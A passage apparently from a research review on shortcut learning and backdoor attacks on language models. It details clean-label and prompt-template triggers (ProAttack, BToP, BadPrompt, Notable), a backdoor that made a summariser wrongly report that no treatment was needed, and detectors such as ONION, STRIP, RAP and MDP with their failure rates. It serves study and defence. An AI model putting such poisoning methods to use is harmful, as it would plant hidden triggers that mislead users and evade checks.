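| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 96.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 76.9 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 97.5 | 48.5 |
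| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 3.6 |

GPT-4 was not misled by this cue. The largest LLaMA model, given three examples, called nearly every pair an entailment, even though its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at about 58%. The three random examples may have shifted the model's default answer towards entailment, since they could hardly have taught it that overlap means entailment. On HANS, such a shift would produce the same results as following the cue.

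Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Within the LLaMA family, the results with three examples support this. But the 7B model scored only 40.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing gives 33%, so its better result on HANS is weak evidence of understanding. GPT-4 was the strongest model overall and the most robust on this test, though its size is not public.

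Even GPT-4 did badly with other cues. When Yuan and colleagues added an obviously true clause containing a negation to each hypothesis, its accuracy with three examples fell from 83.9% to 49.7%. The added clause should not logically change the label, although some readers might object to a hypothesis that mentions something absent from the premise. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer often helped. With no examples, it raised LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on the contradicting overlap pairs from 40.7% to 69.7%. All these models are several generations old.

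### A cue planted in the prompt

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether a model learns a cue from the prompt itself. They wrote prompts with four demonstrations and added a cue, either a common word or a neutral sentence, to the demonstrations of one class, keeping the labels correct. They then added the same cue to test texts from the other class and measured how far accuracy fell. This is in effect a clean-label backdoor placed in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

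The models were two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The cue had little effect on OPT unless it was in both the demonstrations and the test texts. Adding it only to the demonstrations changed accuracy on sentiment tasks by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test texts changed it by less than 4. With the cue in both, GPT-2 large's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 63.3% to 12.2%, far below guessing. The next table averages the OPT results over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset.

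| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With the word cue against it | With the sentence cue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 77.3% | 51.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 77.4% | 57.3% |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 71.1% | 57.1% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to exploit shortcuts, and their paper became a standard reference for that claim. The averages only partly support it. The word cue lowered the 13B model's accuracy by 18.9 points and that of the smaller models by between 5 and 10. The sentence cue lowered accuracy by about 30 points at every size, and the 13B model still ended up more accurate than the two smallest. Comparing drops also puts models with higher initial accuracy at a disadvantage, because they have more to lose. In a separate task, extracting a film director's name or a departure date, the 13B model's performance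 dropped less than the 1.3B model's in all four comparisons, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

In prompts with eight demonstrations, putting the cue in one did more damage than putting it in all four from its class. Tang and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. Choosing demonstrations that scored well on ordinary validation data gave no protection. Masking each word in the prompt and measuring the change in the output did identify the cue, which could help a user who suspects that a prompt has been tampered with.

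Cues can also get into a prompt by accident, for example when the texts of one class happen to be longer than those of another. Schoch and Ji (2025) tested the effect of such differences in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*. They gave models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters 16 demonstrations, using the shortest texts of one class and the longest of the other. Accuracy was then lower on test texts whose length didn't match the demonstrations of their class. The effect usually appeared from about eight demonstrations and grew stronger up to 32, the most they tried. On HANS, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce it. They found no consistent effect of model size among OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

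Tang and colleagues found that adding examples had the opposite effect, with smaller drops as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. The kind of cue may explain the difference. An added sentence is easy to detect from very few examples, so more demonstrations mainly clarify the real task, whereas length varies in every text, so a model needs several examples to learn the pattern.

Schoch and Ji also tried to use demonstrations to reverse a length bias that a model had acquired from fine-tuning on 200 examples. Randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted the bias, but demonstrations with the opposite bias overcorrected and gave the model that bias instead. A user who wants to correct for a suspected cue is therefore better off with balanced examples than with examples skewed the other way.

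### Demonstrations that fit two rules

When a cue and the real task both predict every label in the prompt, which one the model follows depends on its earlier training. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 16 demonstrations that fitted two rules equally well, labelled "0" or "1" so that the label words gave no hint. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the two rules give different answers. A model with no preference would follow each rule half the time.

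| Intended task and competing cue | Base GPT-3 follows the cue | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Sentiment or length | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Sentiment or source (film or restaurant review) | 43.9% | 7.6% |
| Toxicity or words in capitals | 67.6% | 51.2% |
| Entailment or word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 88.5% | 34.1% |

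Both versions nearly always chose sentiment over punctuation and length. On entailment, a harder task, the base model usually followed the cue, while the version further trained to follow written instructions favoured entailment. The two versions also differ in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole difference. The comparison does not test the effect of model size.

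Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards entailment and away from overlap. Replacing half the demonstrations with ones that contradict the cue worked best, but it requires the user to know what the cue is. It lowered the share of answers that followed the cue from 69.5% to 45.1% in the base model and from 39.2% to 26.9% in the other. A written instruction lowered the share to 62.1% and 29.1%, and meaningful label words made little difference.

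Tang and colleagues' prompts were also consistent with two rules, but their cue did far more harm. The sentence cue cut OPT-13B's SST-2 accuracy from 96.0% to 62.3%, while punctuation had almost no effect on GPT-3. The gap could come from the models, the number of demonstrations (four for OPT-13B and 16 for GPT-3), or the cues, since every review ends in some punctuation mark but a repeated irrelevant sentence is unusual. Neither experiment separates these explanations, so the GPT-3 result is not evidence that other planted cues would have little effect on the model.

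A few clear examples can outweigh many ambiguous ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a test in which Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, had to turn verbs into the past tense. Seven of its ten demonstrations used verbs that don't change in the past tense, so copying the word also fitted those examples. The model still got 95% right. Its representations of the three clear examples depended on the ambiguous ones around them, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced these with representations computed without the ambiguous examples.

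More recent models still need demonstrations that make the rule clear. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight demonstrations that either fitted several rules or pointed clearly to one. On both tasks, which asked for the name of a sport or a person, accuracy was higher with the clear demonstrations, and the difference generally grew with the number of demonstrations. Ambiguity therefore still matters at this size, but neither task measures how often such a model would follow a planted cue in a sentiment prompt.

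### Why the findings on scale disagree

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which larger models were no better at avoiding shortcuts, or were worse. It distinguishes between shortcuts learned in earlier training and those acquired from the demonstrations, which helps explain why results conflict. Better pretraining can help a model avoid relying on word overlap, because the model has already learned more about how word order changes meaning. But larger models are also better at learning new patterns from a prompt, including planted cues.

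*Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task of the second kind. Its demonstrations correctly label bets as worth taking or not, but the good bets happen to win and the bad ones happen to lose. The test cases break that link. According to the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models started near chance and fell below it once their training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Up to a point, more training made them worse at ignoring a cue that came with correct labels.

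*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on prompts in which up to half the demonstrations had flipped labels. Among models that reached at least 70% accuracy on clean prompts, those with more capacity tolerated more flipped labels. This is little evidence that they would also resist clean-label cues, because a model that can interpret the text can discount a label that contradicts it, and clean-label examples contain no such contradiction.

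The scoring method can matter as much as the model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes Gemma and Llama models that often answered every demonstration before the real question, so a program that reads only the first line records the answer to the wrong item. For one cue, the original Llama model scored 0.065 when such lists counted as no answer, and 0.539 when the researchers excluded the lists that never reached the question. This difference could easily reverse a comparison between two model sizes.

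## 2023: the prompt itself becomes the trigger

An attacker can hide a trigger more easily in wording that already belongs in the input. A prompt-based classifier receives every text inside a template, and in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023), Zhao and colleagues used that template as the trigger. Their attack, ProAttack, adds no strange words and changes no labels. It reached high attack success rates on few-shot classifiers but usually lowered clean accuracy, and the paper's tables do not fully support some of its claims.

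### Earlier attacks relied on inserted words

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, planted a backdoor in a pretrained model before the user had chosen a task. Their attack, BToP, trains the model further on 30,000 unlabelled sentences. Whenever the text contains one of six rare tokens, this training pushes the vector at the blank towards a value fixed for that token. Later fine-tuning on a few examples changes the model only a little, so the token still produces its fixed vector, which favours one of the user's labels. The attack uses six tokens because the attacker cannot know in advance which label each one will favour.

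BToP's success rates on six datasets ranged from 98.1% to 100%, with 16 training examples per class on four of them and 64 on the other two. An input counted as a success if any of the six trigger tokens changed the prediction, which is easier than making a chosen trigger produce a chosen label.

*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attacks continuous prompts, which replace the template's words with trainable vectors. The attacker is a service provider that trains the classifier for a customer. BadPrompt picks a separate trigger for each text, made of words that already indicate the target label, and gives every poisoned example that label regardless of its true class. With RoBERTa-large and two poisoned examples out of 32, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on three datasets.

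Cai and colleagues also found that few-shot training makes attacks harder. Two older methods had even higher success rates, but they reduced clean accuracy to about 50% on the two-class datasets, which is no better than guessing. When a classifier learns from 32 examples, a few poisoned ones can reduce its accuracy so much that the user will notice.

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *NOTABLE* that BadPrompt assumes the user will deploy the classifier without retraining it, and that BToP works less well when the user's template comes from an automatic search. Their own attack, Notable, ties nonsense tokens to words that users often choose as label words, such as "yes" and "good". They poisoned 10% of a dataset unrelated to the user's task. After users retrained the model on clean data, the backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six test datasets.

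These attacks are noticeable in different places. Someone who downloads a BToP or Notable model never sees the poisoned training texts, but the attacker has to put the odd token in the input to use the backdoor. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest filtering out words that don't fit their surroundings. BadPrompt's words look more natural, but many of its labels are wrong, so a label check would expose it if the customer could inspect the provider's training set. A 2023 tutorial at the language-processing conference EMNLP described attacks that insert words and change labels as less stealthy.

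Zhao and colleagues present ProAttack as free of both weaknesses, but in their comparison they wrongly list BToP as an attack that changes labels and uses a short phrase as its trigger. BToP trains on unlabeled text, and the phrase comes from a separate attack in the BToP paper. That attack searches for phrases that mislead an untampered model, and it succeeded only about half the time.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that clean-label poisoning survives data cleaning and manual relabelling better than poisoning with changed labels, but can require up to ten times as many poisoned examples. In a 16-shot classifier, an attacker has only 16 examples of the target class to alter.

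### Counting templates and labels

ProAttack uses two templates, both ordinary descriptions of the task. Template B goes only on some examples of the target class. Template A goes on every other example, including the rest of the target class. The table shows a 16-shot sentiment classifier in which the target label is "positive" and eight positive reviews carry template B.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
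|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 8 | 16 | 33.3% |
| Template B | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| All examples | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Each of the 32 training examples has a sensible template, a natural review and a correct label, so the pattern is visible only when the examples are compared. Every example that uses template B is labeled positive, while those that use template A are labeled negative twice as often as positive.

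A classifier that used only the template, and predicted "positive" for B and "negative" for A, would get 24 of the 32 examples right, or 75%. With *K* examples per class and *m* positive examples carrying template B, its accuracy on the training set is (*K* + *m*)/(2*K*), which rises with each altered example.

Clean-label attacks are usually difficult because a classifier can predict the label from the text alone, but this is probably less of an obstacle in few-shot training. Eight favourable reviews can express praise in different words, but all eight contain the same template B. A classifier trained on only 32 reviews may learn the template more easily than the meaning of praise. If it relies on the template, the attacker can put a negative review inside template B and get the answer "positive".

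The same count shows why ordinary users may get more wrong answers. They put every text in template A, and about half of their reviews may be positive, but the classifier has learned from the training set that only a third of such inputs are. Suppose the words alone give a review a 60% chance of being positive, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Template A halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or about 43%, so the classifier answers "negative". A classifier that combined the two pieces of evidence this way would mislabel most reviews whose words alone gave them a 50% to 67% chance of being positive, because it would call them all negative when most were positive.

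The problem should be smaller with larger training sets, because a classifier that has learned the task well is rarely so unsure. Results from Zhao and colleagues agree with this. They altered 1,000 of the 6,920 examples in the full SST-2 training set, and BERT-large reached 99.92% attack success with 93.00% clean accuracy, against 92.67% for a clean classifier that also used templates. If half of the examples belonged to the target class, that class made up about 42% of the examples under template A, a skew that did not measurably reduce clean accuracy.

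### What a few altered examples achieved

In their few-shot experiments, Zhao and colleagues altered two to ten training examples. The table shows their results for BERT-large on SST-2, alongside shares calculated from the counts.

| Altered examples | Share of all 32 | Share of the target class | Target-class share under template A | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 12.83% | 88.25% |
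| 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 42.9% | 41.12% | 81.88% |
| 6 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 38.5% | 84.21% | 83.96% |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 96.49% | 81.11% |
| 10 | 31.25% | 62.5% | 27.3% | 99.56% | 80.40% |

Two altered examples had almost no effect. The attack's success rate was 12.83%, which ordinary errors could explain entirely, since a clean classifier with templates was 88.08% accurate and so misclassified about 12% of the reviews without any backdoor. The success rate more than doubled between four and eight altered examples. The attack became reliable only when half of the target class carried the trigger template, and by then clean accuracy was about seven points below the clean classifier's.

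The decline in clean accuracy fits the skew towards the other class, but it isn't smooth, and the paper's tables give standard deviations only for the full training sets. They also give clean accuracy only for all classes combined, so they don't show whether the extra errors fall on the target class, as would be expected from the count.

The results for BERT-large were similar on the other four datasets: OLID (offensive tweets), CoLA (grammatical sentences), MR (film reviews) and TREC (types of question). Two altered examples already had more effect on these datasets, with success rates from 27.58% on MR to 57.74% on OLID. With ten, all four rates were above 96%. As the number of altered examples rose from two to ten, clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CoLA and by between 5.8 and 8.2 points on the other three.

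Results for other models were less predictable. The next table shows attack success with six altered examples. Six is a smaller share of the training sets for OLID (48 examples) and TREC (96) than for the other three datasets (32 each).

| Dataset | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.21% | 87.06% | 100% | 96.16% |
| OLID | 77.82% | 34.31% | 96.65% | 97.49% |
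| CoLA | 91.54% | 59.78% | 99.31% | 97.36% |
| MR | 90.43% | 81.99% | 99.81% | 63.79% |
| TREC | 99.26% | 99.54% | 48.28% | 95.40% |

The success rate exceeded 95% in half of the 20 combinations, and the lowest was 34.31%. Altering more examples didn't always raise it. On MR, GPT-Neo's success rate fell from 63.41% with two altered examples to 48.41% with four, and reached only 57.97% with eight.

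Some of the highest attack success rates came from classifiers that performed poorly on clean inputs. XLNet on SST-2 reached a 100% success rate with six altered examples, but its clean accuracy was 56.12%, slightly above chance. Such a classifier may have learned little except the template, and a user who tested it on ordinary reviews would not deploy it. RoBERTa-large on TREC had a success rate of 99.54% and a clean accuracy of 45.00%, compared with 82.60% for its counterpart trained on clean data with templates.

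Comparing ProAttack with BadPrompt gives some idea of how much correct labels weaken an attack. Both attacks targeted RoBERTa-large on MR with 16 examples per class. With two poisoned examples, BadPrompt's attack success rate passed 97%, while ProAttack's was 46.34%, rising to 93.25% with eight. BadPrompt also fits its triggers to the text, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

### How the claims compare with the tables

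Zhao and colleagues write that GPT-Neo's attack success was over 95% with only six altered examples on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC. But their table shows 63.79% for MR and 97.36% for CoLA, which the sentence leaves out, so they may have written MR when they meant CoLA.

The paper also reports attack success of nearly 100% across all five datasets and four models. Those 20 results range from 83.49% to 100% and average 96.5%, with 15 above 95%. Each comes from the number of altered examples, between four and ten, that the paper lists as best for that model and dataset. For RoBERTa-large on SST-2, the reported success rate was 100% with five altered examples, but 84.87% with four and 87.06% with six. An attacker who supplies data and never sees the finished classifier could not have known that five would work best. The paper says the team measured the attack on validation data for CoLA, MR and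 TREC.

Zhao and colleagues' claim that clean accuracy improves significantly in few-shot training needs the most correction, because they compare the attacked classifier with one trained without a template. That comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the benefit of using a template. The fairer baseline is a clean classifier with a template, which the paper also reports. The table averages the results over the four models.

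| Dataset | Clean, no template | Clean, with template | Attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5% | 83.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% |
| OLID | 65.9% | 68.8% | 64.4% | 94.4% |
| CoLA | 58.8% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| MR | 65.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 93.3% |
| TREC | 75.4% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96.2% |
| Average | 67.3% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 96.5% |

Of the 20 attacked classifiers, 15 were more accurate than the version without a template, but only six were more accurate than the clean version with one. On average, the attack reduced accuracy by 2.6 points. On SST-2, all four models lost 6.8 to 13.6 points.

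The baseline without a template was also unusually weak. RoBERTa-large scored 50.19% on SST-2 and 50.47% on MR without one, so it had learned nothing useful, and almost any working classifier would look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues got 81.4% on SST-2 with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same number of examples.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the gain with GPT-Neo on CoLA, where clean accuracy rose from 55.99% without a template to 70.37% under attack. But about 69% of the sentences in CoLA's public validation set are grammatical, so labelling every sentence "grammatical" would score about the same. All four attacked classifiers scored between 68.7% and 71.2%. The template count may explain this. If the target label was "ungrammatical", template A would have tilted the classifier towards "grammatical", the correct label for most of the test set. A classifier that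 had learned only the templates would then have an accuracy of about 69% and an attack success rate of 100%. CoLA accounts for three of the six cases in which the attacked classifier beat the clean classifier that used a template.

The small average loss on TREC also makes sense. TREC has six classes of 16 examples each, so altering eight examples from the target class lowers its share under template A from one in six to one in eleven. This mostly affects that class, and the other five remain balanced among themselves.

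It isn't entirely clear what kind of classifier produced these numbers. The paper says at one point that the model's guess for the blank decides the sentiment, but its training section describes a feed-forward layer that turns a vector for the input into class probabilities, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the experiments used such a layer, they show the effect of a template as extra text. A classifier that starts from meaningful label words already has some information about the task, so it might depend less on the template.

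Plots of the models' internal representations support the basic mechanism in either case. Zhao and colleagues report that inputs formed groups in the attacked classifiers that were absent from the clean ones, and that in most few-shot cases the size of the new group matched the number of altered examples. They suggest that a defender could use this to isolate the poisoned data.

### Radiology reports and shared templates

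A journal version of the work, published in 2025, extends the attack from classification to summarisation. *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an account by Nanyang Technological University, describes an experiment in which a model summarised radiology reports. The trigger was an everyday way of asking for the summary. In 78% to 81% of requests worded this way, the model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed.

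Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) adds that summary quality stayed close to that of clean models. NTU's account doesn't give the rate for an untampered model given the same wording, so part of the 78% to 81% could be ordinary error. Even so, the attack suits summarisation better than film reviews. People phrase their own requests to a summariser, so a particular wording can reach the model even if the attacker has no access to the operator's template.

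Zhao Shuai, the first author, told Help Net Security that users often adopt prompt templates that others have published. He argued that an attacker could introduce a backdoor without causing noticeable anomalies by tampering with the prompts in open datasets or other shared resources. *POISONPROMPT* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) describes marketplaces for prompts and a business model in which specialists write prompts that service providers license.

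Yao and colleagues also showed that a supplied prompt can carry a backdoor by itself if the attacker has trained its tokens or vectors for a particular model. Their attack left the model's weights frozen, poisoned 5% of the data used to train the prompt, and succeeded at least 90% of the time on six datasets. It still needed extra trigger tokens in the input.

ProAttack requires the attacker to decide which training examples get which template. An attacker could do this through a public dataset whose texts already come inside templates, but not through a list of recommended templates. A mix of template wordings in the dataset would not look odd, since its makers may vary them on purpose.

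If the operator then adopts template B for all inputs, almost every input will get the target label, and the first routine test will reveal the fault. If the operator adopts template A, the backdoor stays inactive until template B or something like it reaches the classifier. Xie and colleagues found that parts of the trigger template or similar prompts can also activate the backdoor, so this could happen by accident.

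Shared templates make the threat plausible for systems that train on data already formatted with prompts and let users word their own requests. Neither NTU nor Help Net Security reports a case outside the laboratory.

A defender who has the training set can look for this pattern without knowing the trigger, by counting how often each template occurs with each label. If someone had assigned template B at random to eight of the 32 examples, all eight would be positive only about once in 800 times. The chance is about 1 in 110 for six altered examples, 1 in 20 for four, and almost 1 in 4 for two. On BERT-large and SST-2, the attacks that worked were the ones this count would flag. The check requires the defender to know where the template ends and the text begins. The existing defences that Zhao and colleagues tried, such as searching inputs for out-of-place words, did not reliably stop ProAttack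 on every dataset.

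## 2023: detecting triggered inputs with only a few clean examples

Counting templates against labels requires the training set. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have that set, but can still check each incoming text before trusting the model's answer. Most checks alter the text slightly, run a model again and look for a response that ordinary texts don't produce. A handful of clean examples is a poor basis for deciding how unusual that response must be before the text is flagged. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* therefore introduced masking-differential prompting (MDP), a detector for users with 16 examples per class. MDP missed about 5% of triggered inputs in the paper's main tests, where three older methods missed between 27% and 81% on average. But it missed about 22% with ordinary templates made of words, and the paper's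 tests did not include ProAttack.

### Four ways to check a text

ONION, published in 2021, looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. It uses a separate language model, the smallest GPT-2, to compute the text's perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the words badly. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity again. *MSDT* (2022) gives the suspicion score of word *i* as

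$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where *p₀* is the perplexity of the whole text and *pᵢ* the perplexity without that word. Suppose that a review has a perplexity of 300, and that deleting a nonsense token lowers it to 80. The token scores 220. Deleting a word that the sentence needs usually raises the perplexity, which gives a negative score. ONION removes words that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

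ONION looks for words that raise perplexity, so triggers in normal English are hard for it to detect. On SST-2, Xie and colleagues found that Notable's nonsense tokens raised perplexity by 365.91 and BToP's trigger by 72.59, but ProAttack's template raised it by only 9.47.

STRIP makes several copies of a text, replaces some of the words in each and classifies the copies. Predictions for an ordinary review should become less certain or less consistent as its words change, while a trigger should keep producing the same label. STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, and flags texts whose entropy stays too low. The replacements can also remove the trigger. In the MDP tests, STRIP used five copies and replaced a quarter of the words in each. If every word is equally likely to be replaced, a one-word trigger survives in all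 five copies only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, needed only two predictions per text. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its vector, leaving the rest of the model alone, until adding the word to a clean text lowers the probability of a chosen class by a moderate amount. If *d* is the drop in probability, the training loss for each clean example is

$$\lambda \max(0,\, c_{\text{low}} - d) + \max(0,\, d - c_{\text{up}})$$

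With *λ* = 1 and limits of 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is 0 for a drop of 0.2, 0.05 for a drop of 0.05 and 0.1 for a drop of 0.4. The defender then adds the word to each incoming text that the model assigns to the protected class. If the probability of that class hardly drops, the text is suspicious, because a trigger should outweigh the added word. Yang and colleagues found that a rare-word trigger in a classifier of Amazon reviews produced the target label more than 99% of the time, even when the surrounding text consisted of random words.

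RAP and STRIP both look for triggers that override the rest of the text. The explanation given for this strength assumes that the attacker changes the labels of poisoned examples, so the model must learn to follow the trigger despite everything else in the text. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so the model may never learn to let the trigger override strong evidence against it. RAP and STRIP might therefore work less well on clean-label backdoors, although a weaker trigger would also be less useful to the attacker.

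The fourth method, syntactic paraphrasing (SCPD), rewrites every text in a fixed sentence structure before classifying it. This is meant to destroy the trigger but keep the meaning, so the user doesn't have to decide which texts are suspicious.

### ONION and SCPD against ProAttack

Zhao and colleagues tested ONION and SCPD on classifiers they had backdoored with ProAttack, which uses a prompt template as its trigger. They trained these classifiers on full datasets, so the results don't show how well either defence would work in the 16-shot setting. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

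| Dataset and model | No defence | ONION | SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 91.68 / 100 | 89.23 / 75.00 | 75.45 / 41.23 |
| SST-2, BERT-large | 93.00 / 99.92 | 91.92 / 81.35 | 77.21 / 31.91 |
| OLID, BERT-base | 84.49 / 100 | 84.26 / 97.48 | 74.01 / 98.91 |
| OLID, BERT-large | 84.57 / 100 | 83.10 / 99.58 | 74.13 / 98.74 |
| AG's News, BERT-base | 93.55 / 99.54 | 93.34 / 97.20 | 78.39 / 38.80 |
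| AG's News, BERT-large | 93.80 / 99.03 | 92.92 / 54.78 | 79.45 / 21.15 |

SCPD removed most of the backdoor's effect on SST-2 and AG's News, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic. On SST-2 with BERT-base, it cut attack success from 100% to 41.23%. Part of what remained was probably ordinary error, because the classifier now mislabelled about a quarter of clean reviews too. That is a very high error rate for a defence that has to rewrite every text, including the harmless ones. On the offensive tweets in OLID, SCPD lowered accuracy by over 10 points and barely reduced attack success.

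ONION reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points but left attack success at 75% or more in five of the six cases. The exception was BERT-large on AG's News, where success fell to 54.78%, compared with 97.20% for BERT-base. This gap is surprising because ONION scores words without using the classifier, so with the same threshold it would delete the same words for both. The two classifiers may respond differently to a damaged template.

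### Setting a threshold with 16 examples

A detector that scores each text needs a cut-off. Researchers often choose one that flags 5% of clean texts, then measure the share of triggered texts that get through. The literature calls the rate of false alarms on clean texts the false rejection rate, and the rate of missed triggered texts the false acceptance rate.

RAP sets its cut-off using clean examples of the protected class, of which a 16-shot user has 16. The intended false alarm rate is 5%, but 5% of 16 examples is less than one, so the user can do little better than use the most extreme score. The resulting false alarm rate averages 1/17, or about 6%, over many draws of examples, but it could be very different for any one user. There is a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that none of the 16 examples comes from the most extreme tenth of clean texts, which makes the rate exceed 10%. There is also a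 15% chance that the rate is below 1%, in which case the detector will tend to miss more triggered texts. With 1,000 clean examples, the rate would usually be within 1.4 points of 5%.

The older methods also use clean data in other ways. STRIP takes its replacement words from training examples and chooses words that are typical of one text but rare in others, which is hard to estimate from 32 reviews. RAP has to train its added word on the same few texts. The MDP tests targeted a 5% false-alarm rate on the training data for all three detectors, but their rates on test data ranged from 0.1% to 16.2%.

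### How masking-differential prompting works

MDP compares each new text with the few clean examples the user has. It puts each clean example into the template and stores the probabilities the model assigns at the blank to all the words in its vocabulary, not just the label words. These stored distributions are called anchors, and a 16-shot classifier with two classes has 32 of them.

For a new text, MDP computes the model's distribution *k* at the blank and measures how far it is from each anchor *a* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

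$$D_{\text{KL}}(k \,\|\, a) = \sum_v k(v) \log \frac{k(v)}{a(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero if the distributions are identical. The text now has 32 distances, which rank the anchors from nearest to farthest.

MDP then makes 50 copies of the text, masks about a fifth of the words in each at random, and recomputes the distances. It compares each new ranking with the original using Kendall's coefficient, which is the number of anchor pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If it varies too much over the 50 masked copies, MDP flags the text.

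In an invented example with three anchors, a triggered review is closest to the positive examples. Masking ordinary words leaves the ranking of the anchors unchanged, but masking the one-word trigger reverses it. If each of 50 copies hides a fifth of the words, about 40 have a rank correlation of 1 with the original and 10 have −1, so the standard deviation is 0.8. For a clean review, perhaps 48 copies keep the ranking and the other two swap one pair of anchors, which lowers their correlation to 1/3. The standard deviation is then 0.13.

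MDP looks like the opposite of STRIP, which flags texts that react too little. Both assume that the trigger decides the label, but STRIP relies on the trigger usually surviving the changes to the text, while MDP relies on masking removing it from only some copies. MDP can also adjust the prompt during training so that masking affects clean examples less, which makes triggered ones stand out more.

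### The attacker's dilemma

The researchers prove a limit on attacks for a simplified version of the method. It has two classes, a vocabulary of two words and a single anchor. The text contains *n* words, one of which is the trigger, and the defender masks each word in turn. While the trigger is visible, the model gives the target label a probability of at least *κ⁺*. When the defender masks the trigger, the probability falls to *κ⁻* or less. If the anchor's own target probability is *p\**, the distance of a copy from the anchor is

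$$h(p) = p \ln \frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

Masking gives at best *n* − 1 copies at one distance and one copy at another. The standard deviation of such a set is the gap between the two distances times √(*n* − 1)/*n*. To stay at or below a detection threshold *γ*, the attacker therefore needs

$$|h(\kappa^+) - h(\kappa^-)| \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma$$

Take a text of 16 words, a threshold of 0.1, an anchor probability of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 when the trigger is masked. The right-hand side is 16/√15 × 0.1, or 0.413. The masked copy's distance is *h*(0.1) = 1.758, so the other copies must have a distance of at least 1.758 − 0.413 = 1.345. That keeps the target probability at about 0.205 or below. The attack needs more than 0.5 to change the label, and at 0.5 the standard deviation would already be 0.30, three times the threshold. In this example, an attacker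 cannot both succeed and escape detection. (The paper's formula for when this happens contains a 1 that is correct only for base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms it should be ln 2.)

The guarantee weakens as texts get longer, because one masked copy among many contributes less to the standard deviation. With the same numbers, a trigger could reach a probability of 0.5 undetected in a text of about 155 words. The working detector avoids this by masking a fifth of the words each time, so a one-word trigger disappears from about a fifth of the copies however long the text is. But it also compares rankings instead of raw distances, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

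### How much MDP missed

The tests used RoBERTa-large, five datasets and five attacks. The classifiers used continuous prompts instead of templates made of words. The attacker had the full training set, and the defender had 16 clean examples per class. The table shows the percentage of triggered texts that each detector missed.

| Attack on SST-2 | STRIP | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
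| Rare word (BadNets) | 87.44 | 9.28 | 64.28 | 1.77 |
| Neutral sentence (AddSent) | 72.56 | 26.72 | 37.50 | 3.53 |
| Rare words, planted in the lower layers (LWP) | 89.39 | 7.39 | 43.77 | 4.78 |
| Rare word, planted in its word vector (EP) | 72.06 | 12.89 | 58.11 | 0.73 |
| Several words that must occur together (SOS) | 87.56 | 32.56 | 51.28 | 0.00 |
| Average, five attacks on five datasets | 81.1 | 26.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 |

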